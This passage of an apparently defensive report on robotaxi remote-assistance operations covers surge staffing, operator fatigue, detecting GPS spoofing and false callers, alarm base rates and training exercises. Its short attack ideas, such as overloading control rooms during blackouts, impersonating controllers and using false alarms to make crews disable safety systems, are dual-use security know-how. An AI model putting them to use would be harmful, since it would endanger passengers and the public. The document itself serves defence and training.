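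Waymo has since changed its software and its alerts. A sudden increase in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alarm. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they ask for help less often. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said cars at dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company would not tell the hearing its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had given Senator Markey both totals two weeks earlier.

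An attacker could try to cause the same overload without breaking into a Waymo computer. Cutting power to the traffic signals along a few main streets might be enough, and so might using traffic cones as in the airport example. It would be even easier to wait for an ordinary blackout and then phone in a false emergency while the control room staff are too busy to call back and check.

### Comparing the remedies

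A company can reduce the number of requests, add people, answer the urgent requests first, take cars off the road or share the work with another centre. The second column of the table gives the least that each remedy would have to achieve for 70 people to keep up with the hypothetical surge of 15,000 requests an hour.

| Remedy | Needed at 15,000 requests an hour | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
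| Fewer requests | Cars settle 44% of their questions alone | No human check on those decisions | The cars meet something new |
| Reserve staff | 55 more people answering | Wages for people who are usually idle | They log in too late, or the data link is down |
| Priority rules | Cannot close the gap; they decide who waits | Time spent sorting; long waits for the rest | Most requests are urgent, or callers fake urgency |
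| Smaller active fleet | 1,320 of 3,000 cars off the road | Lost fares and stranded passengers | Cars stall on the way to a parking place |
| Second centre | 55 spare people at the other site | Another site and more accounts to protect | The same surge reaches both sites |

Reducing requests is the only remedy that costs less per car as the fleet grows, because one software change applies to every car. Motional's experience suggests how far this can go. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, though these shares do not show how much the total fell. But a company can remove only the requests it has anticipated. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting situations for which they had no script. An attacker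 would look for such a situation. The ability to mark a region as blacked out also needs protection, probably under the two-person rule, because an intruder who misused it could remove a human check from many cars at once.

Reserve staff can help with a question that no programmer anticipated. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reported that Cummings wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week divided by 40), so 55 permanent extra desks would require about 230 people. On-call staff cost less but start later. If they need 20 minutes to log in, the surge of 15,000 an hour could already have stopped most of the cars it will stop. Waymo has incident managers on duty around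 the clock and over 100 specialists on call, but coordinating a crisis is a different job from answering cars' questions. Anyone who answers those questions needs current certification.

Priority rules take little effort to write and should exist before anything goes wrong. A car in front of a fire station should come first, followed by cars in the middle of junctions. A question about whether a cabin is clean can wait until the next day. If a fifth of the 15,000 requests are urgent, 40 people can answer those with hardly any waiting, leaving 30 for the rest. Smith observed that cars can be trapped behind other cars, so the first one to help may be the one blocking five others, even if its request came last. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created some kind of triage system.

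The company could also let one assistant answer for every car at the same junction. This could greatly shorten the queue, but one wrong answer or stolen account would then send all those cars forward. The company could let one person send a group "hold" but require two people to approve a group "proceed".

Withdrawing cars is the most dependable way to reduce a backlog when the company doesn't understand its cause. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. In the worked example, 1,320 cars stop whether or not the company acts, but if it acts early they can stop in parking places. Cars sent back to a depot may cross the same dark junctions and send the same requests for help, so it helps to park them nearby first. Waymo did this in San Francisco,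 where it had its cars pull over and then brought them back in waves.

The company should decide in advance when to stop accepting new trips, so that a supervisor does not have to argue for losing revenue during a crisis. It could, for example, stop when the expected wait passes one minute. With 70 people answering, that happens when 140 cars are waiting. The queue takes 14 minutes to reach that length at 9,000 requests an hour, but just over one minute at 15,000. A rule based on the rate of new requests would therefore work better for a very fast surge than one based on waiting time.

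Even a company that knows trouble is coming may leave some cars stranded. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and at least two Waymo cars stalled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet when it paused service at about 11 a.m. An attacker gives no such warning. Withdrawing the cars keeps the streets clear, but it also gives an attacker who wants to shut down the service what they want.

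A second centre protects mainly against losing the first. If one of four equal centres failed, about 52 of the 70 people would remain, and they could answer some 6,300 requests an hour, which is ample on an ordinary day. Extra centres do not help with a surge if they all draw on the same 70 people, unless some of those people work for a fleet in another city where demand is low that evening. A second centre also does not help if the mobile network in San Francisco fails, because the cars cannot reach either centre.

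It probably makes sense for most companies to cut the predictable questions and write the priority rules now, then withdraw cars early in a surge while reserve operators log in. Koopman and Cummings would also grant permits for large fleets only to companies that show they can handle a large-scale failure. That seems reasonable, because the company collects the fares but the fire department deals with much of the obstruction in such a failure.

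### Shift length and fatigue

All these calculations assume that the 70 people work equally fast at every hour. If tiredness raises the average answer time from 30 seconds to 35, they can handle 7,200 requests an hour instead of 8,400, the same loss as having ten fewer people. At 9,000 requests an hour, the queue would then grow three times as fast.

The companies' shifts differ considerably. The table gives the arrangements in their letters to Senator Markey.

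| Company | Working time | Breaks and rest |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating three and four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
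| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, such as 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. | Assistants can log out for a break when tired |

Aurora's shifts average 42 hours a week and need only two handovers a day, so staff have to explain a developing problem to the next shift less often. But a surge in the eleventh hour of a shift would reach people who have already worked ten hours. Waymo's example shifts overlap by an hour, and an attacker who knew the roster would avoid that time because both teams are present.

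Breaks also reduce the number of people answering. If Waymo's 70 assistants took May Mobility's ten-minute breaks, about eight would be away at any time, and the other 62 could answer roughly 7,400 requests an hour. A supervisor facing a long queue will want to cancel the breaks. That adds eight people at first, but if everyone slows down, the team may soon answer fewer requests than it would have with breaks. Hampshire and colleagues, who compare the job to air traffic control, cite research showing that people under stress become less flexible and consider fewer alternatives. A stressed assistant is more likely to accept a caller's plausible story.

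When tired assistants log out, Waymo's system immediately removes them from the pool and automatically reassigns their tasks. This works well on a normal day, but in a surge each departure leaves more work for those who remain. The extra work gives them more reason to leave, or to stay on when they shouldn't if they feel guilty about their colleagues. Waymo can avoid some of this by working out how many assistants it can spare before it sets the threshold for withdrawing cars.

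People also have to be willing to admit that they are tired. Interiano describes a policy at Aurora against retaliation for reporting fatigue, and May Mobility says that removing tired assistants is not disciplinary. Tesla's operators need not continue if they report fatigue, but drowsiness on the job can lead to dismissal, so an operator who has already begun to nod off has a reason not to report it.

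An attack may outlast a shift, so it would be better to call in half the reserve, tell the other half to sleep, and take more cars off the road to make up the difference. If the company calls in everybody at 5 p.m., the whole reserve will be tired by midnight, and the people due at 5 a.m. may already have worked all evening.

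## Noticing an attack

Rested operators with short queues can still miss an attack, because most attacks first look like ordinary faults. A car that reports the wrong position may have a spoofed satellite receiver or a broken one, or it may be next to a tall building that reflects the signal. The operator sees the same wrong position in all three cases. Faults are far more common than attacks in most places, so an operator who assumes a fault is usually right.

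After a fault, the operator can generally trust the remaining instruments and follow a checklist. *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a leaking hydraulic system. Pilots expect a low-pressure alert, then perhaps a low-fluid alert, and they know how the aircraft will handle afterwards. During an attack, they don't know which instruments to trust or what will happen next. An attacker who knows the checklist can even use it to make the pilots take a particular action.

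Much of the evidence on how people notice attacks comes from flight and drone simulators, where researchers can stage attacks safely. The results may not transfer fully to a remote assistant, who sees a stopped car for half a minute and then moves on to another.

### Pilots who mistook an attack for a fault

The most recent of these experiments, *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), put 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna and fed them false data in three flights. In one flight the data led them towards the wrong airport, in another it led them towards the wrong one of two parallel runways, and in the third it made their speed appear to fall to zero soon after take-off. In every flight, all 30 seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed.

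In the simulation, beginners took 52 seconds on average to respond and the most qualified students took 42, but a faster response did not always mean a correct diagnosis. The experienced students were more likely to radio someone when they were unsure, which is a good habit because that person may have information the attacker cannot alter. Students at every level tended to look for signs that confirmed their first guess, though this finding is tentative because it depends on one analyst's judgement of their behaviour. The simulation left out alarms and air traffic controllers, either of which might have helped.

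Gontar and colleagues had earlier tested whether a warning helps. They told their pilots that the study was about cockpit design, so nobody expected an attack. In the simulated attack, a needle that points to a radio beacon swung round several miles too early, as if the aircraft had already passed it. Each pilot flew twice, once with a warning from the controller that the aircraft might be under cyberattack and once without. One group had the attack on both flights and the other on neither.

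| Situation | Pilots who turned at the right place |
|---|---|
| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 |
| Attack, correct warning | 7 of 10 |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 |
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 |

The warning seems to have helped the pilots under attack, but there were so few pilots that the difference could be chance. The false warning may have done some harm, since three pilots whose aircraft were working turned at the wrong place.

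The attack also drew the pilots' eyes away from their speed, altitude and attitude readings. Pilots with neither an attack nor a warning spent about 60% of their viewing time on these readings, while those attacked without warning spent 35%. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator, warns crews that stress can narrow their attention to one technical issue, and tells them to keep to the usual order of flying the aircraft first, then navigating, then communicating.

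### Evidence that the attacker does not control

To tell an attack from a fault, or from normal operation, an operator needs at least one source of information that the attacker cannot change. Two displays that take their data from the same receiver will agree even when both are wrong.

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) exposed 30 airline pilots to three simulated attacks, one of which falsified the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The false signal brought them in 107 metres too high, towards a point two kilometres too far along the runway, and no alarm sounded. Many noticed the problem only when they could see the lights beside the runway, which all show white when an aircraft is too high. Twenty-six pilots abandoned the approach, on average just over a minute before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well enough to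 correct their path and land.

The lights were good evidence because the attacker's transmitter could not change their colour. In thick fog, though, the pilots would have seen them much later. The pilots also knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not what kind to expect or when, so they may have been more suspicious than a normal crew.

In the Durieux experiment, the simulator could not falsify the moving map, so a student being led to the wrong airport could have noticed by comparing the map with the main flight display. A real spoofer would probably falsify both, because both use the satellite position.

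### Checking a drone's position by camera

Researchers at Duke University tested an independent check with people controlling several simulated drones. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 34, each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They had to steer the drones around hazards, count road junctions at each target and decide whether drones had been hacked.

In a simulated attack, a drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course while the map showed a false position. The participant received a message 10 to 20 seconds later that the drone might have been hacked. Seven of the 15 messages each participant received were false alarms. To check a message, the participant compared the drone's camera picture, which the attacker could not alter, with the map at the reported position. If the two did not match, the participant could take over the drone and send it home.

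Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. In 65% of sessions they judged more than 80% of the messages correctly, without special training in how to search. But twelve participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged an attack. The researchers reported this as 17% of participants, but twelve out of 36 is a third. They seem to have divided by the 72 sessions instead.

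What participants looked at made some difference. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, break down 641 of these checks:

| Feature compared | Share of checks | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59% | 15% |
| Changes in terrain, such as a coastline | 24% | 20% |
| Buildings and other landmarks | 17% | 19% |

An unusual road junction may be easier to recognise than a building, so a company could plan routes that pass such junctions. The order in which people search seems to matter less. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two main search strategies and found no significant difference in how often they led to the right answer.

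Participants who took longer over their checks were wrong more often, but difficult cases probably take longer, so this does not show that hurrying helps. Controlling six drones instead of three did not measurably reduce detection, but average damage from hazards rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulator's scale. Participants with more video-game experience detected attacks better.

These results probably overstate how well operators would do at work, because messages prompted participants to check and about half of those warnings were real. The attacks were also abrupt. Elfar and colleagues consider a more careful attacker, who adds a small error at each step so that the drone's sensors don't detect the attack. Their software plans the route and chooses when the operator should compare the camera image with the map. It prioritises places where the view would look clearly different if the drone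 were off course.

In the worked example, the operator had to make more than four checks before the software could guarantee the drone any chance of reaching its target against the worst possible attack. The human test of this planning only involved comparing still images. People with enough time found places on the safer route harder to confuse with the target, but people in a hurry showed no clear difference.

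A robotaxi assistant could make the same comparison between camera and map if someone spoofed a car's satellite position. The comparison would be useless against an intruder who had taken over the data link, because the intruder could falsify both the picture and the position. The assistant would then need a source outside the link, such as a passenger's own phone or a field worker near the car.

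### When the alert is missing

The Duke participants always received a message, but a real detector will miss some attacks. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of such misses in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*. At the University of Virginia, 32 US Air Force officers supervised a simulated unmanned ground vehicle through eight missions. An automatic aid called Sentinel was supposed to alert them to cyberattacks, but in some missions it missed an attack or raised a false alert.

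When the Sentinel aid raised a false alert, the researchers rated 95% of the officers' responses as highly desirable. When it missed an attack on the vehicle, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. The researchers rated about 17% of these responses as less desirable and another 22% as relying too much on Sentinel.

An alert made the officers suspicious only when there was also an attack. According to Gay, in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, an alert can prompt a wider search for information, which can create suspicion. This may help explain why false alerts did so little harm, since officers who looked further would have found nothing wrong.

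Gontar's pilots had less opportunity to investigate. Their controller did not say which system was affected and then banned further radio contact, so they could not ask. An alert is probably more useful if it identifies the suspect system, includes a rough level of certainty and shows the operator where to check. Gontar and colleagues recommend the first two.

A later Virginia project asked drone pilots to choose how to confirm a simulated attack and how to recover from it, when better solutions took more mission time. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that pilots should keep some suspicion even when no alert appears, and should not blindly follow the system's recommendations. This is sensible advice, but staying suspicious is difficult when nothing happens for months.

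### Rare attacks and familiar automation

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this with simulated office work. Each participant handled 300 e-mails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount.

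A filter that stops most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". Suppose a filter removes 57 of 60 malicious e-mails. The reader will probably miss a larger share of the three that remain. The filter is still worth having, because a reader who missed all three would miss no more than one who missed 5% of the original 60. But the company should not assume that its staff will catch as large a share of attacks as before.

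An attacker can exploit this by attacking rarely. The experiment did not test rates below 1%, and attacks on a vehicle fleet may be far rarer than that. E-mail also differs from a camera feed, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain.

Operators may pay even less attention as they get used to a reliable machine. Gontar and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted reliable systems more. They also cite a 2016 study of automated driving by Hergeth and colleagues, in which people who trusted the system more monitored it less often. These findings suggest that operators will check less as months pass without trouble, but they don't measure that decline in a control room or show how fast trust and monitoring change.

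An operator who has grown familiar with a system may check it less carefully than in the first week of the job, even when fully alert after a rest. A break will not fix this, whereas it does help with the half-hour limit on visual attention that Bainbridge described. In Uber's Tempe crash, which did not involve an attack, the safety driver had stopped watching the road, but we cannot tell from one crash how much familiarity contributed.

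Experience can also help. In the Durieux experiment, the most qualified pilots trusted GPS slightly more than the others did, though the difference was only marginally significant. But they responded about ten seconds sooner than beginners and spread their attention more evenly across the instruments. They presumably learned to compare instruments when they learned to fly, and a remote assistant may not pick up that habit from handling routine requests.

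### Why most alarms are false

The likelihood that an alarm indicates a real attack also depends on the base rate, which is the share of events an operator sees that are attacks. If one session in 10,000 involves an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal sessions, fewer than 1% of its alarms will indicate real attacks.

In a million sessions there will be 100 attacks, and the detector will catch 90. It will also raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 sessions. The operator receives 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, or about one in 112. In general:

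share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the base rate, d is the share of attacks the detector catches and f is the share of normal sessions in which it raises an alarm.

The second row of the table below is based on a detector that Australian researchers tested on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle. Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* reports that the detector stopped 99% of attacks in which someone intercepts the vehicle's communications, with a false alarm rate below 2%. The table uses 2%, and the figures in the other rows are invented.

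| Sessions with an attack | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 2% | 1 in 203 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.01% | About 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | About 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 1% | 99 in 100 |

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves the value of an alarm much more than catching the last few attacks does. A fleet with 3,000 assistance requests an hour, as in the earlier staffing example, would get 30 false alarms an hour if 1% of requests triggered one. If each took five minutes to investigate, they would keep two and a half people constantly busy.

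False alarms also change what operators do. In another attack that Smith and colleagues simulated, a collision-avoidance system kept warning pilots about aircraft that did not exist. Pilots must obey its instructions to climb or descend, and on average they followed more than four before reducing the system's sensitivity. By the end, 26 of the 30 pilots had lowered the sensitivity, and 11 of those had switched the system off. Twelve pilots also switched off a ground-proximity alarm after a false warning to pull up.

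Most of these pilots had correctly recognised that the alarms were false, but switching off the collision system also removed its protection against real aircraft. An attacker could therefore use false alarms to make the crew disable a safety system. Several pilots became suspicious partly because there were so many alarms, when they normally saw at most one such instruction a year. A robotaxi company could likewise treat a sudden flood of alarms as a possible attack on the detector.

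The base rate of attacks varies by location. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), from a group that campaigns for more resilient navigation, quotes a report that almost all flights from Europe towards Asia and the Middle East encounter GPS interference. The report counts jamming as well as spoofing, but a pilot on such a route has good reason to believe a GPS alarm. The same alarm is more likely to be false on a domestic route with little interference.

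Companies can pool reports to find where anomalies are common. A captain would see only one ship's odd position, but *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) used position broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels. It looked for impossible locations and movements on each ship, then grouped the anomalies to find regions where someone was spoofing GPS.

Pooling alarms from several cars makes them more informative. Suppose a spoofer affects a whole street, and the operator acts only when the detectors in two cars both raise an alarm. If the detectors err independently, the operator will catch 81% of attacks and act on a false alarm once in 10,000 sessions. With the original base rate, about 45% of these double alarms are real, compared with one in 112 alarms from a single car. In practice, tall buildings or a faulty software release might fool both cars at once, so the improvement would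 be smaller.

### Comparing the remedies

The experiments support some of the main remedies more than others. Several tested independent checks and alerts with human participants, but none tested whether planted attacks keep operators alert over months.

| Remedy | Tests on operators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | Air Force officers and airline pilots received correct and false alerts | People rely on it when it misses an attack |
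| Independent check | Duke participants compared camera and map; airline pilots used runway lights | The attacker may control both sources |
| Staged confirmation | Drone pilots at Virginia chose confirmation steps, but not at a realistic base rate | Each stage rejects some real attacks |
| Planted test attacks | None over months; the e-mail experiment shows only that people miss fewer attacks when attacks are common | Operators may mistake a real attack for a test |

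Automatic detection has to come first for anything fast, but it will miss some attacks. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* cites a flight-software company's warning that sophisticated spoofing can evade the basic consistency check in many GPS receivers. The Virginia results suggest that a company should also tell operators which attacks its detector is likely to miss, so that they don't treat the absence of an alert as proof of safety.

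In staged confirmation, an alarm leads to a simple check, and only a suspicious result leads to a more demanding one. The Duke participants recognised 78% of real attacks and wrongly confirmed 16% of false alarms. If an operator checked each of the 10,089 alarms with the same accuracy, about 70 real attacks and 1,600 false alarms would remain, so one confirmed alarm in 24 would be real. A second, independent check of the same accuracy would leave about 55 real attacks and 256 false alarms, so roughly one in six would be real.

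That is a large improvement, but the company now confirms only 55 of the 100 attacks, whereas the detector alone caught 90. A safer procedure would be to take a small precaution at the first alarm, such as holding the car where it can stop safely, and reserve drastic measures for confirmed attacks. The calculation is also probably optimistic, because about half of the Duke participants' messages were real, whereas people who know that 111 alarms in 112 are false will be tempted to dismiss them all.

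Planting test attacks would make suspicious events more common. To raise the rate from one in 10,000 to 1%, a company would need to add about 100 tests to every 10,000 real sessions. An assistant who answers 340 requests in a shift would see three or four tests. But Sawyer and Hancock's participants did worst at 1%. Reaching 5% would take about 525 tests per 10,000 real sessions and add about 5% to the staff's workload.

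The tests should use copies of past sessions so a wrong answer cannot move a real car. Operators should know that tests occur but not when, and they should report every suspicious session in the same way, whether or not they think it is a test. The company also needs to protect the test schedule, because an intruder who learned the schedule could attack during a test and hope the security team would ignore the reports.

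## Training and exercising operators

Operators are unlikely to catch a planted attack if nobody has shown them what an attack looks like. In their letters to Senator Markey, the seven companies describe seemingly thorough training for ordinary requests, but they write almost nothing about attacks.

Waymo's trainees attend lectures on the driving system, shadow working assistants, practise on recordings of real events and then use the live tools under supervision. They must pass a certification test for each type of request before they answer it live. All assistants recertify every six months, and team leads coach them monthly. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including its training, and spent several days at one of the centres.

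Tesla gives operators classroom and behind-the-wheel training, and a team lead evaluates them. They then work through simulated cases based on real ones, and the team lead evaluates them again before approving them for live work. Interiano lists coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments at Aurora. Motional's programme takes about 60 days. May Mobility's trainees start with simulations, move to real vehicles on private roads and finish with supervised work on public ones. When May Mobility finds a session that an assistant could have handled better, it turns the session into a new simulation.

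A company could use the same tools to practise responding to a false position or a fraudulent caller. But a library of recorded events probably contains few or no attacks, so someone would have to write the attack scenarios. Waymo mentions "multi-level training programs" in its answer about cybersecurity but doesn't explain what they teach, and Zoox regularly tests its staff but doesn't say on what. Some companies may rehearse attacks without disclosing it.

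Performance measures could discourage remote assistants from being suspicious. Waymo scores assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. An assistant who stops to compare a camera image with the map will look slower than one who doesn't. Companies should therefore exclude the time spent on justified checks from handling-time scores.

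### Matching the method to the aim

Operators need to know the rules, recognise an attack and act on it while other requests are waiting. A yearly presentation can teach the rules, but it gives operators no practice in the other two skills. The table matches each aim to a training method, using the airport shuttles as the example.

| Aim | Method | Example | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
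| Know the rules | Short lesson with a test | Which number to ring when a caller claims to be the airfield controller | Whether operators will ring it when the caller is angry |
| Recognise an attack | Simulator | A shuttle's position on the map drifts away from what its camera shows | Whether they would notice on a quiet night when they expect nothing |
| Act under pressure: agree who decides | Tabletop exercise | Managers, operators and a security analyst talk through a false stop order | Whether they can do it quickly |
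| Act under pressure: carry it out | Unannounced drill | A fraudulent call arrives during a busy shift | Attacks too dangerous or disruptive to stage |

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident together. It is inexpensive, and it can reveal that two managers each think the other has the authority to suspend the service. But it doesn't recreate the pressure of having ten shuttles waiting for instructions. An unannounced drill adds that pressure and some danger, because operators may neglect real vehicles while they deal with the invented problem. Someone outside the drill should be ready to take over their work.

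### Phishing training at a hospital

The best evidence on whether security training changes behaviour comes from studies of phishing, in which attackers send e-mails that trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. In 2023 the hospital sent them simulated phishing e-mails in eight monthly rounds, using ten different messages.

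The hospital assigned employees at random to five groups of roughly 3,950 each. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and its advice was either general or about the e-mail the person had just fallen for. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

The trained groups clicked less often than the control group, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of e-mail mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

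The hospital also required everyone to take a security course each year. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the hospital did not randomise when people took the course.

Over half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing e-mail than those who didn't finish theirs. Completing static sessions brought no such benefit, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence that the interactive content itself helped. But more careful people may also have been more likely to finish it.

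The small effect is not limited to this hospital. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees of another organisation, in which those who received training did worse than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, training worked no better than an e-mail warning people of consequences if they failed again. Laboratory studies had found larger benefits, but their volunteers often spent several minutes on the material.

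Some of these findings apply directly to control rooms, because operators receive e-mail too. In a team of 70, cutting the click rate by 1.7 percentage points would prevent about one click per round. If its members behaved like the hospital's staff and decided independently, even the least successful e-mail would have a 72% chance of fooling at least one of them. Hardware login devices and restricted browsing are therefore a better defence against phishing than another lesson.

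The study is weaker evidence on whether practice can teach an operator to recognise a spoofed vehicle. Hospital employees were reading e-mail between other duties and could close the training page, whereas an operator's main job is to judge what is on the screen. A company can also give operators paid time for an exercise and withhold certification until they pass. But making training compulsory may not achieve much by itself, since the hospital's yearly course was compulsory too.

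Companies should use a control group when they test whether training works. Without one, a company whose second test happened to be easier than its first would think its training had worked. A company could train half of its operators this month and the other half next month, and give everyone the same test in between, so that the operators not yet trained serve as the control group.

### Practising with false positions

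In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), 61 certificated seafarers took a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait, and at a set time the simulator gave them false satellite positions. One group had received a briefing on cyberattacks and the other a routine briefing. The group briefed on cyberattacks relied less on the main electronic display, made more independent checks and scored higher on overall performance, and more of its members completed the passage safely. Recordings of their brain activity suggested that they were more alert and less stressed.

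The briefing may have worked partly as a warning, like the one that seemed to help Gontar's pilots, because people who have just heard about cyberattacks will look for them. Each seafarer also made only one run, so the study did not test whether the benefit would last until the next voyage.

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) compared two five-minute training videos. Thirty seafarers watched one about staying aware of the situation and not trusting automation too much, and another thirty watched one about how autopilots, radar and electronic charts work. All 60 then kept watch on a simulated ship whose gyrocompass, the instrument that gives its heading, began to drift by one degree a minute and took the ship off course. This was a fault, but an attacker who falsified the heading could produce the same slow error.

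Fifteen of the participants who watched the awareness video noticed the problem, compared with three of those who watched the technical video. That is a large difference for five minutes of training. But only three of the 60 participants followed the correct procedure through to a full diagnosis. The study had no untrained group, and participants watched their video immediately before the test. The researchers recommend repeating the test after an hour, a day or a week.

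Air traffic controllers are a closer match for remote operators, because they too work at a screen far from the vehicle. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* describes a half-day session in which eight experienced Swedish controllers had to distinguish real traffic from false aircraft on a simulator from Linköping University. The session included three runs, a briefing and videos about the attacks. The results suggest that the training helped the controllers respond, but the group was small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

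None of these studies measured how long the skill lasted. The nearest evidence is again about phishing. Ho and colleagues review research showing that people's scores on security quizzes fall back to their original level within four or five months, and one study found that the benefit disappeared after a month. If the ability to spot a false position fades as quickly, attack training on Waymo's six-month cycle would leave assistants out of practice for much of the time. But a practical skill may last longer than the knowledge a quiz tests. A company could find out by testing a random third of its newly trained operators after one month, another third after three months and the rest after six.

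Professional bodies already recommend this kind of training. Gontar and colleagues want pilots' recurrent training to include cyber-awareness. INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of GNSS* (2025), a guide from an association of tanker owners, covers safety drills and a new competence for seafarers in navigating when satellite signals are unreliable. The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* advises mariners to practise traditional navigation, ideally in a bridge simulator.

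The time training takes is a weak reason to wait for better evidence. Keeping 70 desks staffed around the clock takes about 300 people. If each attended two 75-minute sessions a year, that would total 750 hours, about 0.1% of the 613,000 desk hours the company has to cover.

### A 40-minute exercise

The exercise below takes place at the invented airport with 40 shuttles, four operators and a duty manager. It runs on a copy of the control-room software while other staff look after the real fleet. The exercise team plays the callers, and two observers keep time. Anyone can say "real event" to stop the exercise.

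The operators know they are in an exercise but not what it is about. They must also write a routine report, as the seafarers did in the gyrocompass study, because people at work seldom have only one task.

UK P&I Club's *GNSS disruption at sea*, advice from a ship insurer, lists sudden jumps in position and mismatches between the radar picture and the chart among the signs of disruption. It warns that partial degradation is particularly dangerous because wrong data may still look credible. The exercise therefore starts with a small drift in the reported position.

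| Minute | Injected event | Decision expected | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Requests about bags and cones arrive every two minutes | Answer as usual | Normal answer time and error rate |
| 5 | Shuttle 12's position on the map starts to drift by 5 metres a minute, while its camera picture stays correct | Compare the map with the camera; hold the shuttle in a safe place | Minutes until someone checks or voices a doubt |
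| 9 | Battery and door alarms sound on two other shuttles | Deal with them, then return to shuttle 12 | Whether anyone returns to it without a prompt |
| 13 | Shuttle 12 is now 40 metres out, and three shuttles near it start to drift the same way | Suspect a common cause; tell the duty manager and security analyst | Time until both know |
| 17 | An alarm sounds as a fifth shuttle jumps 300 metres on the map | Stop new trips; approve nothing that depends on the map | Approvals that rely on the map |
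| 20 | A caller posing as the airfield controller asks operators to send all waiting shuttles across the service road | Call back on the listed number | Which number they ring, and what they approve meanwhile |
| 24 | Twelve shuttles request help at once, one of them on the service road | Call in the fifth person; answer the shuttle on the service road first | How long that shuttle waits |
| 29 | The duty manager leaves the room and does not answer the phone | The deputy takes over and keeps the shuttles stopped | Minutes spent waiting for permission |
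| 34 | Positions on the map return to normal, except that shuttle 12 is still 40 metres out | Check each shuttle against a landmark before it moves; keep shuttle 12 parked | Shuttles released without a check |
| 40 | The exercise ends | Each person writes down, alone, what happened and when they first had doubts | Differences between these accounts and the recording |

The alarm at minute 17 comes late enough to show who notices the problem without a prompt. The gyrocompass study had a similar late alarm, and half of the seafarers who noticed the fault did so before the alarm. The burst of requests at minute 24 simulates an attacker trying to exhaust the staff. Shuttle 12 stays wrong at the end because the effects of spoofing can persist. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports American guidance for pilots that these effects can continue after an aircraft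 leaves the affected area.

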